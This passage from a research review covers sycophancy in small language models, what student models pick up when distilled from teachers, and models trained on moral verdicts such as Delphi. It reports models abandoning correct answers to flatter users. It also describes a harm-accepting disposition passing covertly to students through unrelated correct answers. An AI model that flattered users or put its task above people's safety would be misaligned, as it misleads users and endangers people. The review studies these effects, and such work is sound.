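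| Model | Stage | Cleared a writer the forum had blamed | Cleared both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | Pretrained | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| | After fine-tuning | 81.7% | 71.0% |
| | After preference training | 54.2% | 47.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Pretrained | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| | After fine-tuning | 88.4% | 81.1% |
| | After preference training | 90.6% | 87.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Pretrained | 80.0% | 76.3% |
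| | After fine-tuning | 95.2% | 97.5% |
| | After preference training | 99.1% | 99.4% |

After pretraining, SmolLM3 and OLMo 3 each gave nearly the same default verdict whatever the post said. SmolLM3 blamed almost everyone, which makes it look almost free of sycophancy, and OLMo 3 cleared almost everyone, which makes it look completely sycophantic. Neither score measures a tendency to side with the user, so the fall in OLMo 3's score after fine-tuning doesn't show that it became less sycophantic.

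Yang and colleagues give this warning about the pretrained checkpoints, but it also applies to some trained ones. After preference training, Tülu 3 cleared 99% of the writers the forum had blamed, so it might have learned to answer "not at fault" every time. To tell whether a model is judging each case or repeating one answer, a researcher would also need to know how often it blames people who were in the right.

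SmolLM3's scores are easier to interpret after removing unreadable verdicts, which the test counts as not sycophantic. When the forum had blamed the writer, 10.9% of the model's answers were unreadable after fine-tuning and 17.4% after preference training. The model agreed that the writer was at fault in 7.4% of all its answers about these writers after fine-tuning and 28.4% after preference training. Preference training therefore made the model more willing to tell users that they were at fault. The share fell to 17.2% in the final version, which SmolLM3's developers made by merging two checkpoints.

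### Learning to agree from neutral pairs

Preference training had a much larger effect in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. The study used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all its models answered correctly. After each answer, a user objected in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?", without suggesting another answer. OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12.5% of the time after fine-tuning and 31.6% after DPO.

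In half of OLMo 3's main DPO data, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. Under the same challenges, Qwen3-32B gave in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6%. Training the fine-tuned OLMo 3 on these pairs alone raised the rate at which it gave in to 38.1%, while training on the GPT-judged pairs alone raised it to 21.1%. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels lowered the rate to 0.6%, but it also taught the model to write like the weaker Qwen3-0.6B, and its accuracy on the full set of questions fell from 56% to 39%.

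The researchers then trained 15 versions of OLMo 3 with different pairs of teachers from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. If s_C is the rate at which the chosen teacher gives in and s_R the rate for the rejected one, the quantity

ln(s_C / s_R)

explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. This fits the earlier formula for the ideal DPO solution, which depends on the ratio between the distributions of chosen and rejected answers.

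In most of these pairs, the more sycophantic teacher was also the larger one, so the student might have been learning something else that comes with size. In OLMo 2, however, the 32-billion-parameter model gave in less often than the 7-billion-parameter one. Students trained to prefer the larger model's answers gave in 11.9% of the time, compared with 17.9% for students trained to prefer the smaller model's answers, so the students' sycophancy followed their teachers' sycophancy rather than their teachers' size.

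The pairs contained almost no sycophancy. Only 4% were multi-turn conversations, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs. A language model classified 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with an opinion the user had expressed. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false claim, that answer was the chosen one 10.6% of the time.

This rules out the simplest version of the mechanism in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), in which preference data reward agreement and optimization strengthens that tendency. The signal also appears to be spread thinly across the whole dataset. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not reduce sycophancy, and reproducing the original effect took about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs. The result resembles subliminal learning, which the next section covers.

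The student may learn to be more willing to revise its answers, which is sometimes useful. Qwen3-0.6B showed little independent judgment. It almost never changed its answer when the user only objected, but it accepted a specific wrong answer from the user 59% of the time. The model may simply repeat its previous answer unless the user offers another, and a student trained against its answers would learn to avoid doing this.

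The same distinction largely reconciles this study with the audit. Every objection in SycEval names another answer, and DPO raised OLMo 3's score by only 3.3 points. In the neutral-data study, OLMo 3 already gave in to named wrong answers 97.5% of the time after fine-tuning, and DPO left that almost unchanged. Both studies also found that Tülu 3 gave in less often after its own preference training. Retraining it on pairs from the two Qwen3 teachers raised how often it gave in to objections that named no answer from 11.4% to 27.0%.

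### Larger models agree more on some tests and less on others

Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger models were more sycophantic. Their test may favor small models, because to give a sycophantic answer, a model has to work out which position matches the person described. A model that cannot will choose at random and score a neutral 50%.

The teachers in the neutral-data study allow a comparison within newer families. The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer.

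| Model | User objects without naming an answer | User names a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.7% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 5.3% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.6% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.2% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.3% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.9% | 75.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.4% | 97.7% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 27.1% | 53.2% |

When the user only objected, larger Qwen3 and Llama models generally gave in more often, while the larger OLMo 2 model gave in less. When the user named a wrong answer, the largest model in each family gave in less often than the smallest, though the difference in Qwen3 was small. Model family mattered at least as much as size. Qwen3-0.6B was less likely to accept a named wrong answer than a Llama model 13 times as large.

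Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, found a clearer benefit from size. They asked 14 models, from 1 billion parameters up, about 42,600 factual questions, each alone and then with a right or wrong opinion from the user, worded in 21 ways. Larger models were less likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong opinion. The improvement was strongest between 1 and 10 billion parameters and leveled off above that. All the models were still susceptible, and larger models were no better at correcting their own mistakes when the user's opinion was also wrong.

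When the user stated a wrong opinion, models abandoned 19.5% of their correct answers on average. Some of these changes may have been due to instability, because models also abandoned 4.5% of their correct answers when the user suggested the right one. Subtracting these leaves about 15 percentage points that depended on the opinion being wrong.

In geography, users' wrong opinions overturned 11% of correct answers to the easiest questions and 43% of those to the hardest. This supports the idea that limited capacity contributes, since a model with a weak grasp of a fact has less basis for rejecting the user's opinion. But hard questions also produce more lucky guesses, which are easy to overturn.

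### Agreement when the model can judge

A model that defers because it is unsure should give more weight to an expert than to a beginner. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), a bare opinion from the user raised agreement with false beliefs to an average of 63.7%, and the user's claimed expertise changed any one model's rate by at most 4.4 points. Seo and colleagues also found that the user's expertise hardly mattered, but their models responded to some other signs of reliability. Opinions the user was unsure about had the least influence, and a wrong answer attributed to an outside expert lowered accuracy by 16 points. The wording "we think" lowered it the most, by 29 points, though it added no evidence.

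Models also repeat mistakes they could have corrected. Sharma and colleagues chose 15 famous poems that each of five AI assistants could attribute to the right poet. They then asked the assistants to analyze each poem, but credited it to someone else. The assistants often repeated the error without mentioning the real author. These assistants were larger than the small models discussed here, so the result shows that knowing the answer is not enough to prevent sycophancy even in large models.

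*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) comes closest to testing a value judgment. It compared seven models' independent verdicts on people's conduct with their replies to those people. All seven, including GPT-5 and Qwen 2.5 7B, often concluded that someone had acted wrongly but withheld that verdict from that person. At least some of Qwen 2.5 7B's agreement therefore came from how it addressed the user, not from an inability to judge. Running the same comparison on several sizes of one model family, and counting only the cases each model had judged correctly on its own, would show how much of the remaining agreement depends on size.

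## Distillation: what passes from a strong model to a weak one

Some of the small models' sycophancy may have come from the larger models that wrote much of their fine-tuning data. Most research on what a student model learns from a teacher model's answers concerns mathematics and factual questions, where researchers can check whether the answers are correct.

### Style without the facts

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning about distillation in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, mostly on conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31, the training lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to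 15 and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 17 to 10.

The students had learned ChatGPT's style. The last column below compares one ChatGPT answer with another, which gives a rough upper limit on how closely a student could match it.

| Resemblance to a ChatGPT answer | Before training | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
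| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

Narrower training worked better. After training on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test, the 7-billion-parameter model closed 5 points of its 14-point gap with ChatGPT, and the 13-billion-parameter model closed 7 of 11. Gudibande and colleagues believe that fine-tuning mainly helps a model use what it learned in pretraining. They warn that imitating a better-informed teacher may train the student to guess, an effect that Kang and colleagues later measured. One benefit of copying ChatGPT's style was that the students also learned to avoid toxic text.

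Today's small models know far more than earlier ones, but they still copy style. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, studied six student models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The length of R1's reasoning correlates with the time people take on the same problems, at 0.64 on average. For the students, this correlation fell from 0.53 before distillation to 0.34 after it, while the number of tokens they used per correct answer rose about 2.4-fold. Hu and colleagues attribute this to imitation, which gives filler and decisive steps equal weight, rather than to the students' size.

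The students' average accuracy still rose from 85.7% to 90.0%, so they had learned more than verbosity. The style may also have helped. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) finds that a distilled 32-billion-parameter model used connecting words much as R1 does, and suggests that this way of reasoning is more effective.

### Answers that a small student cannot use

*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) tests how well students of different sizes learn from answers unlike their own. Two larger models, Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 3 27B, answered a set of mathematics problems. For each problem, one copy of each student trained on the answer that the student had rated most probable before training, and another copy trained on the answer it had rated least probable. The table gives the average difference between the two copies' scores across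 ten tests, calculated from the published results. A minus sign means that the copy trained on the improbable answers scored lower.

| Student | Best result in one pass over the data | Best result in five passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | −8.5 points | −7.8 points |
| 3B | −10.9 | −6.6 |
| 4B | −9.1 | −2.5 |
| 7B | −7.6 | +1.0 |
| 8B | −4.0 | +1.5 |

Longer training removed much of the deficit at 3 and 4 billion parameters, so part of it was undertraining. At 1.5 billion, four more passes made almost no difference, which is consistent with a real capacity limit. But the students differed in more than size, since they came from different generations of Qwen and the 7-billion-parameter one was specialized for mathematics. Because all five were Qwen models, the answers they assigned low probability may also often have been those in Gemma's style.

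The small students failed by repeating themselves. In one example, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on improbable answers repeated the question and then kept repeating the number 2023. The 3-billion model kept restating a trigonometric identity, and the 7-billion model solved the problem. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) similarly reports that small models distilled from reasoning models repeat themselves and reconsider their work so much that they never give an answer.

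Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found a boundary in nearly the same place. They trained ten students on solutions to 7,500 problems. Every student with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short solutions, and every student with 7 billion or more did better with long, reflective ones. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter teacher with a 72-billion one lowered the average score of a 0.5-billion Qwen student by 3.5 points and raised that of a 7-billion Qwen student by 6.6.

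A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics had much less trouble with long solutions than a general model of the same size. Li and colleagues therefore suspect that small students struggle mainly because they lack knowledge of the subject. If so, better pretraining could extend what small models can learn without adding parameters.

### What a low-capacity student receives

Dang and colleagues also offer a theorem about such students. Teacher and student are both linear classifiers, which decide by a weighted sum of features. The teacher's weights are w\*, the student starts at w₀, and low capacity means that the student can reach only some combinations of weights. After unlimited training, its weights are

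w₀ + P(w\* − w₀)

where P is a projection that keeps only the part of the difference that the data reveal and the student can represent. Suppose a teacher gives an answer to the siblings two points for sharing the work fairly and three for considering the father's wishes. A student that starts at zero and can represent only fairness ends with weights of two and zero.

This picture is too favorable when the data are confounded. In the earlier example, where the longer answer won 70% of the time, the judge gave length no weight. Under the projection, a student that detects only length would also give it zero weight, but the student that minimizes the loss gives it a weight of 0.85. The theorem therefore describes what such a student loses but not the proxy it learns instead.

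### Whether a much stronger teacher does harm

A capacity gap occurs when a student learns less from a stronger teacher than from a weaker one. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) doubt that this matters much in practice. They repeated the experiments by Li and colleagues and also compared the students' scores with their scores before distillation, which the original study had not done. Distillation had made the student worse in most cases. The original results therefore mostly show which teacher harmed the student more, and a developer would not have used either.

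Li and colleagues had also kept only problems that both teachers solved. This isolates the effect of the reasoning, but it removes the extra correct solutions that a stronger teacher can supply. Kajitsuka and colleagues included those solutions and tested 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, distillation reliably helped on 11 tasks, and eight of those still showed signs of a capacity gap. With one teacher that reasoned briefly and one that reasoned at length, only two of ten tasks showed such signs.

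When one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's, whatever their size. This was clearest on only two tasks, sorting words and closing brackets in the right order. When both teachers supplied solutions to the same problems, most of the advantage disappeared, so it had come from more correct examples and not from better reasoning. Most results come from single runs with about 100 test questions, where a difference of five points could easily be chance. The study is good evidence against routinely choosing a weak teacher, but it does not show that small students can follow a strong one's reasoning.

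A more direct test is to have the student finish the teacher's work. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 correct solutions, showed Qwen3 models the first 25%, 50% or 75% of each, and had them write four continuations from each point. The 0.6-billion-parameter model reached the right answer 71.0% of the time, the 1.7-billion model 85.5% and the 4-billion model 91.9%.

Nearly all of the improvement came from solutions that were hard for the smallest model to continue. On those, success rose from 48.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 84.8% at 4 billion, while on the others it rose from 94.0% to 99.1%. A correct solution may therefore be good training material for one student model and nearly useless for another. However, the score includes problems that a model would have solved unaided, so some of the increase reflects larger models being better at mathematics.

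### Copying the teacher's errors

When a student does come to resemble its teacher, it may mostly share the teacher's mistakes. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026) compared distilled students with control networks trained without the teacher's predictions. In one experiment, a tiny language model learned to predict the next character of Shakespeare's text. Distillation raised its agreement with the teacher by up to 10 percentage points where the teacher was wrong, but by only about two where the teacher was right.

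Part of this difference may arise because a control network already agrees with many of the teacher's correct predictions, since both are correct, so distillation can add little agreement there. Agreement on errors starts lower and can rise further. The student's overall accuracy also rose slightly, from 57.4% to at most 58.3%, so copying errors did not cancel the benefit of distillation. In image recognition, however, the controls were often at least as accurate as the distilled students, which suggests that some gains credited to a teacher's knowledge have another source.

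Limited capacity did not cause the copying, since wider students reproduced more of the teacher, including more of its mistakes. When Mason-Williams and colleagues increased the student's width from 10% to 100% of the teacher's, the added agreement with the teacher grew about 2.4-fold on correct predictions and more than fivefold on errors. These networks are far smaller than any current language model, so the exact ratios may not carry over.

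A developer who monitors only how closely the student matches the teacher will not notice. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analyze a teacher that misses one factor in the true task. They compare the student's error against the teacher, E_ts, with its error against the truth, E_t₀s:

Δ = E_t₀s − E_ts

In their model, making the missing factor more important leaves E_ts unchanged and raises E_t₀s. A small E_ts with a large Δ therefore points to a faulty teacher, whereas a student with too little capacity has a large E_ts. A larger student can help when capacity is the problem, but it would only copy a faulty teacher more exactly. Computing Δ requires the true answers, though, and for value judgments a developer has at best the verdicts of other judges.

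### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Students can also acquire traits that are not mentioned in their training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025), who named this effect subliminal learning, prompted a teacher to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats too, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

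With number sequences, the effect largely depends on teacher and student sharing a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that three animal preferences did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested an ability instead of a preference, training students on answers to ordinary, unrelated instructions from a teacher that had been trained to count letters. A student with the same base model as the teacher gained 16.8 percentage points on letter counting. A student built on Nvidia's Nemotron gained nothing, although it had the capacity to learn the task, since direct training brought it to 80.9%.

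The condition has exceptions. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), training on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher led a Llama student to name cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with 57% to 80% for a Qwen student. The paper also cites evidence that traits pass between model families more readily through ordinary language. The previous section's neutral preference pairs are consistent with this, since they passed a willingness to give in from Qwen teachers to an OLMo student.

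What a student learns also depends on how it is trained. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) approximately reconstructed the teacher's prompt from the training data even when the students, including two Llama 3 models, had barely changed. The trait was present in the data, but the students had not picked it up through fine-tuning. The paper suggests that the cause may be LoRA, a common method that trains only a small set of added parameters.

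Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, show that a disposition much closer to a value can pass the same way. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people in pursuit of its task and another to avoid such risks. They then had both copies answer science and mathematics questions and kept only the correct answers. They trained student models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from three model families, on these answers and tested them on scenarios in which a model managing an operation must choose between its objective and people's safety.

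| Student | Taught by the harm-avoiding copy | Taught by the harm-accepting copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | avoids harm in 58.7% of cases | 31.0% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 51.5% | 28.1% |

Ordinary words carried part of the signal. At about 2% of positions, the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens. Leaving these positions out of training cut the gap between the two Granite students from 23.5 points to 9.5, and the gap between the Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6.

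It is less clear that the students learned to care about people's safety in particular, because students of the harm-avoiding teacher also became more reluctant to act when only property was at risk. They may have partly learned general caution, which is more like a default answer than a judgment. The transfer did not consistently extend to their refusals of harmful requests, and it was weaker with teachers built on a Mistral model. Tang and Yen did not test students below 7 billion parameters.

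### Letting the student write first

A student trained on a teacher's finished solutions learns to continue from correct steps, but in use it has to continue from its own steps, which may already be wrong. On-policy distillation, the second step in Alibaba's training of its smaller Qwen3 models, addresses this by training the student to match the teacher on answers the student wrote.

As Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DOPD*, explain, developers can measure the distance between teacher T and student S in two directions:

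forward KL = Σ T(y) · log[T(y)/S(y)]

reverse KL = Σ S(y) · log[S(y)/T(y)]

On-policy distillation usually uses reverse KL, which penalizes a student for writing what the teacher would not. A small student can then concentrate on a few good continuations, whereas forward KL would penalize it for giving low probability to anything else the teacher might write.

*Beyond Imitation* found that reverse KL helped the smallest students most. It raised the 0.6-billion-parameter model's score on competition mathematics by 4.3 points and the 1.7-billion model's by 2.6, but did nothing for the 4-billion model and slightly lowered the 8-billion model's score. The students trained on recorded solutions rather than their own, so the gains came from reverse KL itself.

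For value judgments, reverse KL has a possible drawback. Take the ten medical questions that a student cannot tell apart, seven of which call for a warning, and suppose the teacher is 99% sure of the right choice each time. Forward KL leads the student to warn with a probability of 0.70, the teacher's average. Reverse KL leads it to the normalized geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities, which puts the odds of a warning at

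99^(0.7 − 0.3) = 6.3 to 1

or a probability of 0.86. If the teacher is 99.9% sure, the probability is 0.94. The more confident the teacher, the closer the student comes to a single default answer. No study has yet tested this on value judgments, but it follows from the formula for any student that has to treat the questions alike.

Students also pick up a teacher's dispositions through on-policy training. When Tang and Yen had the two opposed teachers only score tokens that the students had written, students of the two teachers still differed in how often they avoided harm, by 7.4 points for Qwen and 9.1 for Granite. These gaps are much smaller than those from training on the teachers' answers, but the two experiments also used different questions and amounts of data.

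Distillation can also fail when the teacher has information the student lacks. Yu and colleagues gave teachers verified hints about each problem. Students improved slightly faster at first, then got worse, and their answers became less varied. The researchers call this "privilege illusion", because the teacher's lead comes partly from the hints, and the student can copy the results but not the reason for them. They reduced the effect by giving student and teacher the same hints and concentrating on the tokens where the teacher still did better. The same could happen when a judge applies a long rubric that the student never sees.

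### From checkable answers to values

Li and colleagues, Kajitsuka and colleagues, and Tang and Yen all used an answer key to discard wrong solutions before training. No such filter exists for advice to the two siblings, so the teacher's bad judgments stay in the data. Kajitsuka and colleagues also found that a stronger teacher helped mainly by supplying more verified solutions, an advantage with no direct counterpart here. A better judge could still help by making fewer mistakes.

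Imitation of style is also harder to detect without an answer key. Crowd workers and GPT-4 both rated the ChatGPT students highly, and only the factual tests revealed their weaknesses. A student that has learned to write "it is important to consider everyone's perspective" may look just as thoughtful to a judge even if it overlooks the father in every case.

However, some of the difficulties with mathematics may not apply to value judgments. A small student can go wrong anywhere in a long derivation, whereas noticing that nobody has asked the father takes a single step. Hu and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much the gains from distillation can vary by task. Distillation from R1 raised the six students' average score by 12.5 points on formal syllogisms, but by only 2.3 on everyday judgments about causes. The 1.5-billion-parameter model accounted for all of the smaller gain. The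 other five did not improve on average, although most still scored well below R1. The training answers may have contained few causal judgments.

The recovery test from *Beyond Imitation* could be adapted to values, but a correct ending would be weaker evidence of what the student had learned. The first half of a moral argument often reveals its conclusion, so a student could finish it correctly by following the tone. Researchers would need to cut the argument off before its position is clear, then change one morally relevant fact and check whether the student's verdict also changes. Final verdicts are easier to compare, and the next section covers students trained directly on GPT-4's moral judgments.

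## Small models trained on moral verdicts

The best-known early attempt to train a language model on moral verdicts is Delphi. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) took an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5, already trained on common-sense questions, and trained it further on 1.7 million judgments by crowd workers, mostly in the United States. A user typed a short description of an action, and Delphi replied with a verdict such as "It's rude". People sent its public demo more than four million queries, and outside researchers examined its mistakes closely, though Delphi is now mainly of historical interest because T5 is out of date.

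### What Delphi learned from people's verdicts

Delphi agreed with the crowd workers on 92.8% of held-out examples, while GPT-3 agreed on 60.2%. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, adds a score of 79.5% for GPT-4. This comparison favors Delphi, which had seen more than a million verdicts from the same source. GPT-3 reached 82.8% when its prompt included some examples, so on this test, seeing how the crowd workers answered improved its score more than moving to GPT-4 did.

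Delphi was 86.9% accurate when trained on 0.1% of the examples, and the remaining 99.9% added about six points. Training on a mixture of bare actions ("speaking") and actions in context ("speaking loudly in a library") gave 89.7% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for bare actions alone, although the mixed set was a seventh of the size. An 11-billion-parameter T5 did better than a smaller one.

To test the effect of context, the researchers wrote 259 new situations of varying complexity. Delphi's accuracy on them was 16.1 points higher than GPT-3's. Delphi could respond to some small changes in context. It judged that speaking loudly in a library was rude, that it was okay if the library was on fire, and that it was rude again if the speaker had lied about the fire. It also judged that killing a bear was wrong, that killing one to save a child was okay, and that killing one to please a child was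 wrong, so a kind-sounding purpose did not always excuse the action.

A poor excuse sometimes changed Delphi's verdict. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the developers, who illustrate Delphi's trouble with unlawful acts by saying that being in a hurry should never make it acceptable to run a red light. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi judged it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but not $15 billion. Visitors also got the demo to give racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and the developers added a disclaimer within days.

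### Strange, unhealthy or wrong

*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) looked for general principles behind Delphi's verdicts. It adapted three questionnaires that psychologists use on people and reworded many of the items in several ways, because Delphi was sensitive to phrasing. Delphi's answers ranked care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. They also supported treating everyone's welfare equally and rejected harming one person for a greater good. This is roughly the outlook of young, liberal, well-educated Americans, who probably supplied most of the labels.

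Delphi did not apply the principles consistently to individual cases. It approved of pulling a switch that kills one person to save five, though it had rejected such trade-offs in the questionnaire. It disapproved of pushing a man off a bridge for the same purpose, a distinction many people also make. Fraser and colleagues suspect that the more violent word "push" made the difference. Delphi also fully accepted that an action can never be wrong if it accords with the scriptures, but scored only 3.5 out of 10 on the same claim about religious traditions.

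Delphi often judged harmless but unusual actions to be wrong. Fraser and colleagues gave it 16 descriptions of people breaking a convention, such as putting ketchup all over a Caesar salad. Human respondents rated these 0.2 on average, on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4, but Delphi called 11 of the 16 wrong. It could have been using strangeness as a proxy for wrongness, since many wrong actions are also unusual.

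These mistakes could come from a model that cannot tell bad manners from bad conduct, or from a capable model trained on labels that mix the two. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, point out that Delphi's verdicts combine morality with medical advice, religious rules and politics. Delphi answered "you shouldn't" both to drinking coffee if you are pregnant and to drinking coffee if you are Mormon, and called drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad". Its developers deliberately included social conventions because they doubted that anyone can separate these cleanly from moral norms. The ketchup verdict is therefore weak evidence of limited capacity. A better test would be to train the same model on labels that keep the categories apart and compare it with a smaller one.

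Talat and colleagues object more fundamentally that averaging people's verdicts cannot replace the debate through which people form their ethics. Averaging also loses the minority's reasons, whatever the size of the model.

### GPT-4's values in students of five sizes

Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, tried to keep the conflicting reasons. They took 31,000 situations that people had typed into the Delphi demo and had GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties that bear on each. For example, honesty counts against lying to protect a friend's feelings, while the friend's well-being counts in favor. This produced 218,000 labeled considerations and cost about $1,044.

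The students, all built on Flan-T5, ranged from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. They were trained to propose a consideration, judge whether it is relevant, judge whether it supports or opposes the action (or could do either), and explain why. This is one of the cleanest comparisons of how size affects value judgments, because the teacher, the data and the model family stay the same.

| Student | Relevance: agrees with the label | Support or oppose: agrees with GPT-4 | Support or oppose: people accept the answer | People prefer its list to GPT-4's |
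|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60M | 66.0% | 59.7% | 72.3% | 32.0% |
| 220M | 83.5% | 74.5% | 86.3% | 44.9% |
| 770M | 87.2% | 79.2% | 90.3% | 57.9% |
| 3B | 88.4% | 80.8% | 92.0% | 55.5% |
| 11B | 89.1% | 81.9% | 92.6% | 58.3% |

People accepted 93.1% of GPT-4's own support-or-oppose labels, so the 11-billion-parameter student was within half a point of its teacher. Going from 60 to 220 million parameters added about 15 to 18 points of agreement with the labels, and going from 3 to 11 billion added about one. The smallest student learned less, but its size may not be the only reason. Sorensen and colleagues chose the learning rate on the 3-billion-parameter model and used it for the others, so the smallest may also have trained too slowly.

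### Why the scores level off

Scores could stop rising at 3 billion parameters because the task is easy, or because the labels are too arbitrary for anyone to match more closely. The human ratings allow a rough check. Let m be the share of cases in which a student gives GPT-4's label and H the share of its answers that people accept. If people accept the matching answers as often as they accept GPT-4's in general, the share they accept when the student departs from GPT-4 is

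(H − 0.931 · m) / (1 − m)

This gives 41% for the 60-million-parameter student, 80% at 770 million, 87% at 3 billion and 90% at 11 billion. The smallest student was usually wrong when it disagreed with GPT-4, but when the largest one disagreed, people accepted its answer almost as often as GPT-4's. Most of the remaining 18% of disagreements therefore look like cases where more than one label is defensible, so ambiguity in the labels limits how high agreement can go. The estimate is rough because the ratings cover only 700 considerations and the cases on which student and teacher agree are probably easier than average.

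Some of the relevance labels are also wrong, because no one judged whether the irrelevant examples were irrelevant. Sorensen and colleagues made them by taking a consideration from one situation and attaching it to another. Most such mismatches are obvious, which makes the task easy, but a broad value such as respect for others sometimes matters in the new situation too, and a student with perfect judgment would lose points for saying so. The researchers also asked 18 people about each of the 700 considerations. The correlation between a student's relevance score and the share of people who saw the consideration as relevant was 0.31 at 770 million parameters and 0.25 at 11 billion. The largest student was better at matching the labels but no better at predicting people's judgments. Sorensen and colleagues think it may be overconfident.

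The situations are also easy because most are a single phrase that states the decisive fact. The 3-billion-parameter student identified consent as a reason against a kiss "when he doesn't agree" and health as relevant "when he is sick". But a letter about two siblings arguing over their father doesn't state that his wishes matter. Spotting that omission is closer to proposing considerations, a task for which the evidence is harder to interpret.

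Three of the students appeared to beat their teacher at that task, but their results depended partly on how they generated their lists and how long the lists were. Each student produced 100 candidates, dropped those it judged irrelevant and removed near-duplicates. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the same data to write its list in one go won only 42.5% of comparisons with GPT-4, so the procedure added 13 points without adding parameters. The raters also preferred longer lists. The 3-billion-parameter system won 58.0% of comparisons when the researchers adjusted it to produce 11 items on average, and 39.0% when they cut it to five. GPT-4's lists averaged seven.

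Length can be only part of the explanation, though. The 60-million-parameter student generated 8.5 items per situation and lost badly. The 3-billion-parameter system produced about 11 items with or without the relevance filter but won only 51.9% without it, so filtering by its own relevance judgments added about six points at equal length. With 400 ratings per system, the differences among the three largest students could easily be due to chance.

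### How the verdicts hold up on new tasks

The students' knowledge carried over to other moral datasets, but their sense of where to draw the line did not. Sorensen and colleagues turned the 3-billion-parameter student's considerations into a single verdict on an action a by adding them up:

V(a) = Σ relevance(v) · valence(v)

where v runs over the considerations and valence is positive for support and negative for opposition. They tried this, without further training, on parts of the Norm Bank.

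| Source of the situations | Always the commonest label | Student, no further training | Student, after fitting to the labels | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Stories | 50.0% | 75.4% | 76.2% | 86.5% |
| ETHICS | 51.6% | 77.9% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Social Chemistry | 46.7% | 48.2% | 63.0% | 78.0% |

The first two sources label actions only as good or bad. Social Chemistry also has a neutral label, and there the student did hardly better than always giving the same answer. Fitting a simple logistic regression to its outputs, without changing the student, raised its score by 15 points. The outputs contained the relevant information but did not match what these annotators counted as neutral. This kind of mismatch can cause a low score on an unfamiliar moral test, and it probably explains at least part of Delphi's lead over GPT-4 on Delphi's own data.

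The same problem has appeared in small models fine-tuned to imitate GPT-4 as a judge of other models' answers. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang et al., 2024) found that these judges could match or beat GPT-4 on test data similar to their training data, but that they did worse than GPT-4 on other evaluation schemes and were more easily swayed by superficial qualities. The paper concludes that fine-tuning had turned them into classifiers for one task. Testing a small judge only on held-out verdicts from the same source would not reveal this.

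### Moral reasoning in models of 3 to 123 billion parameters

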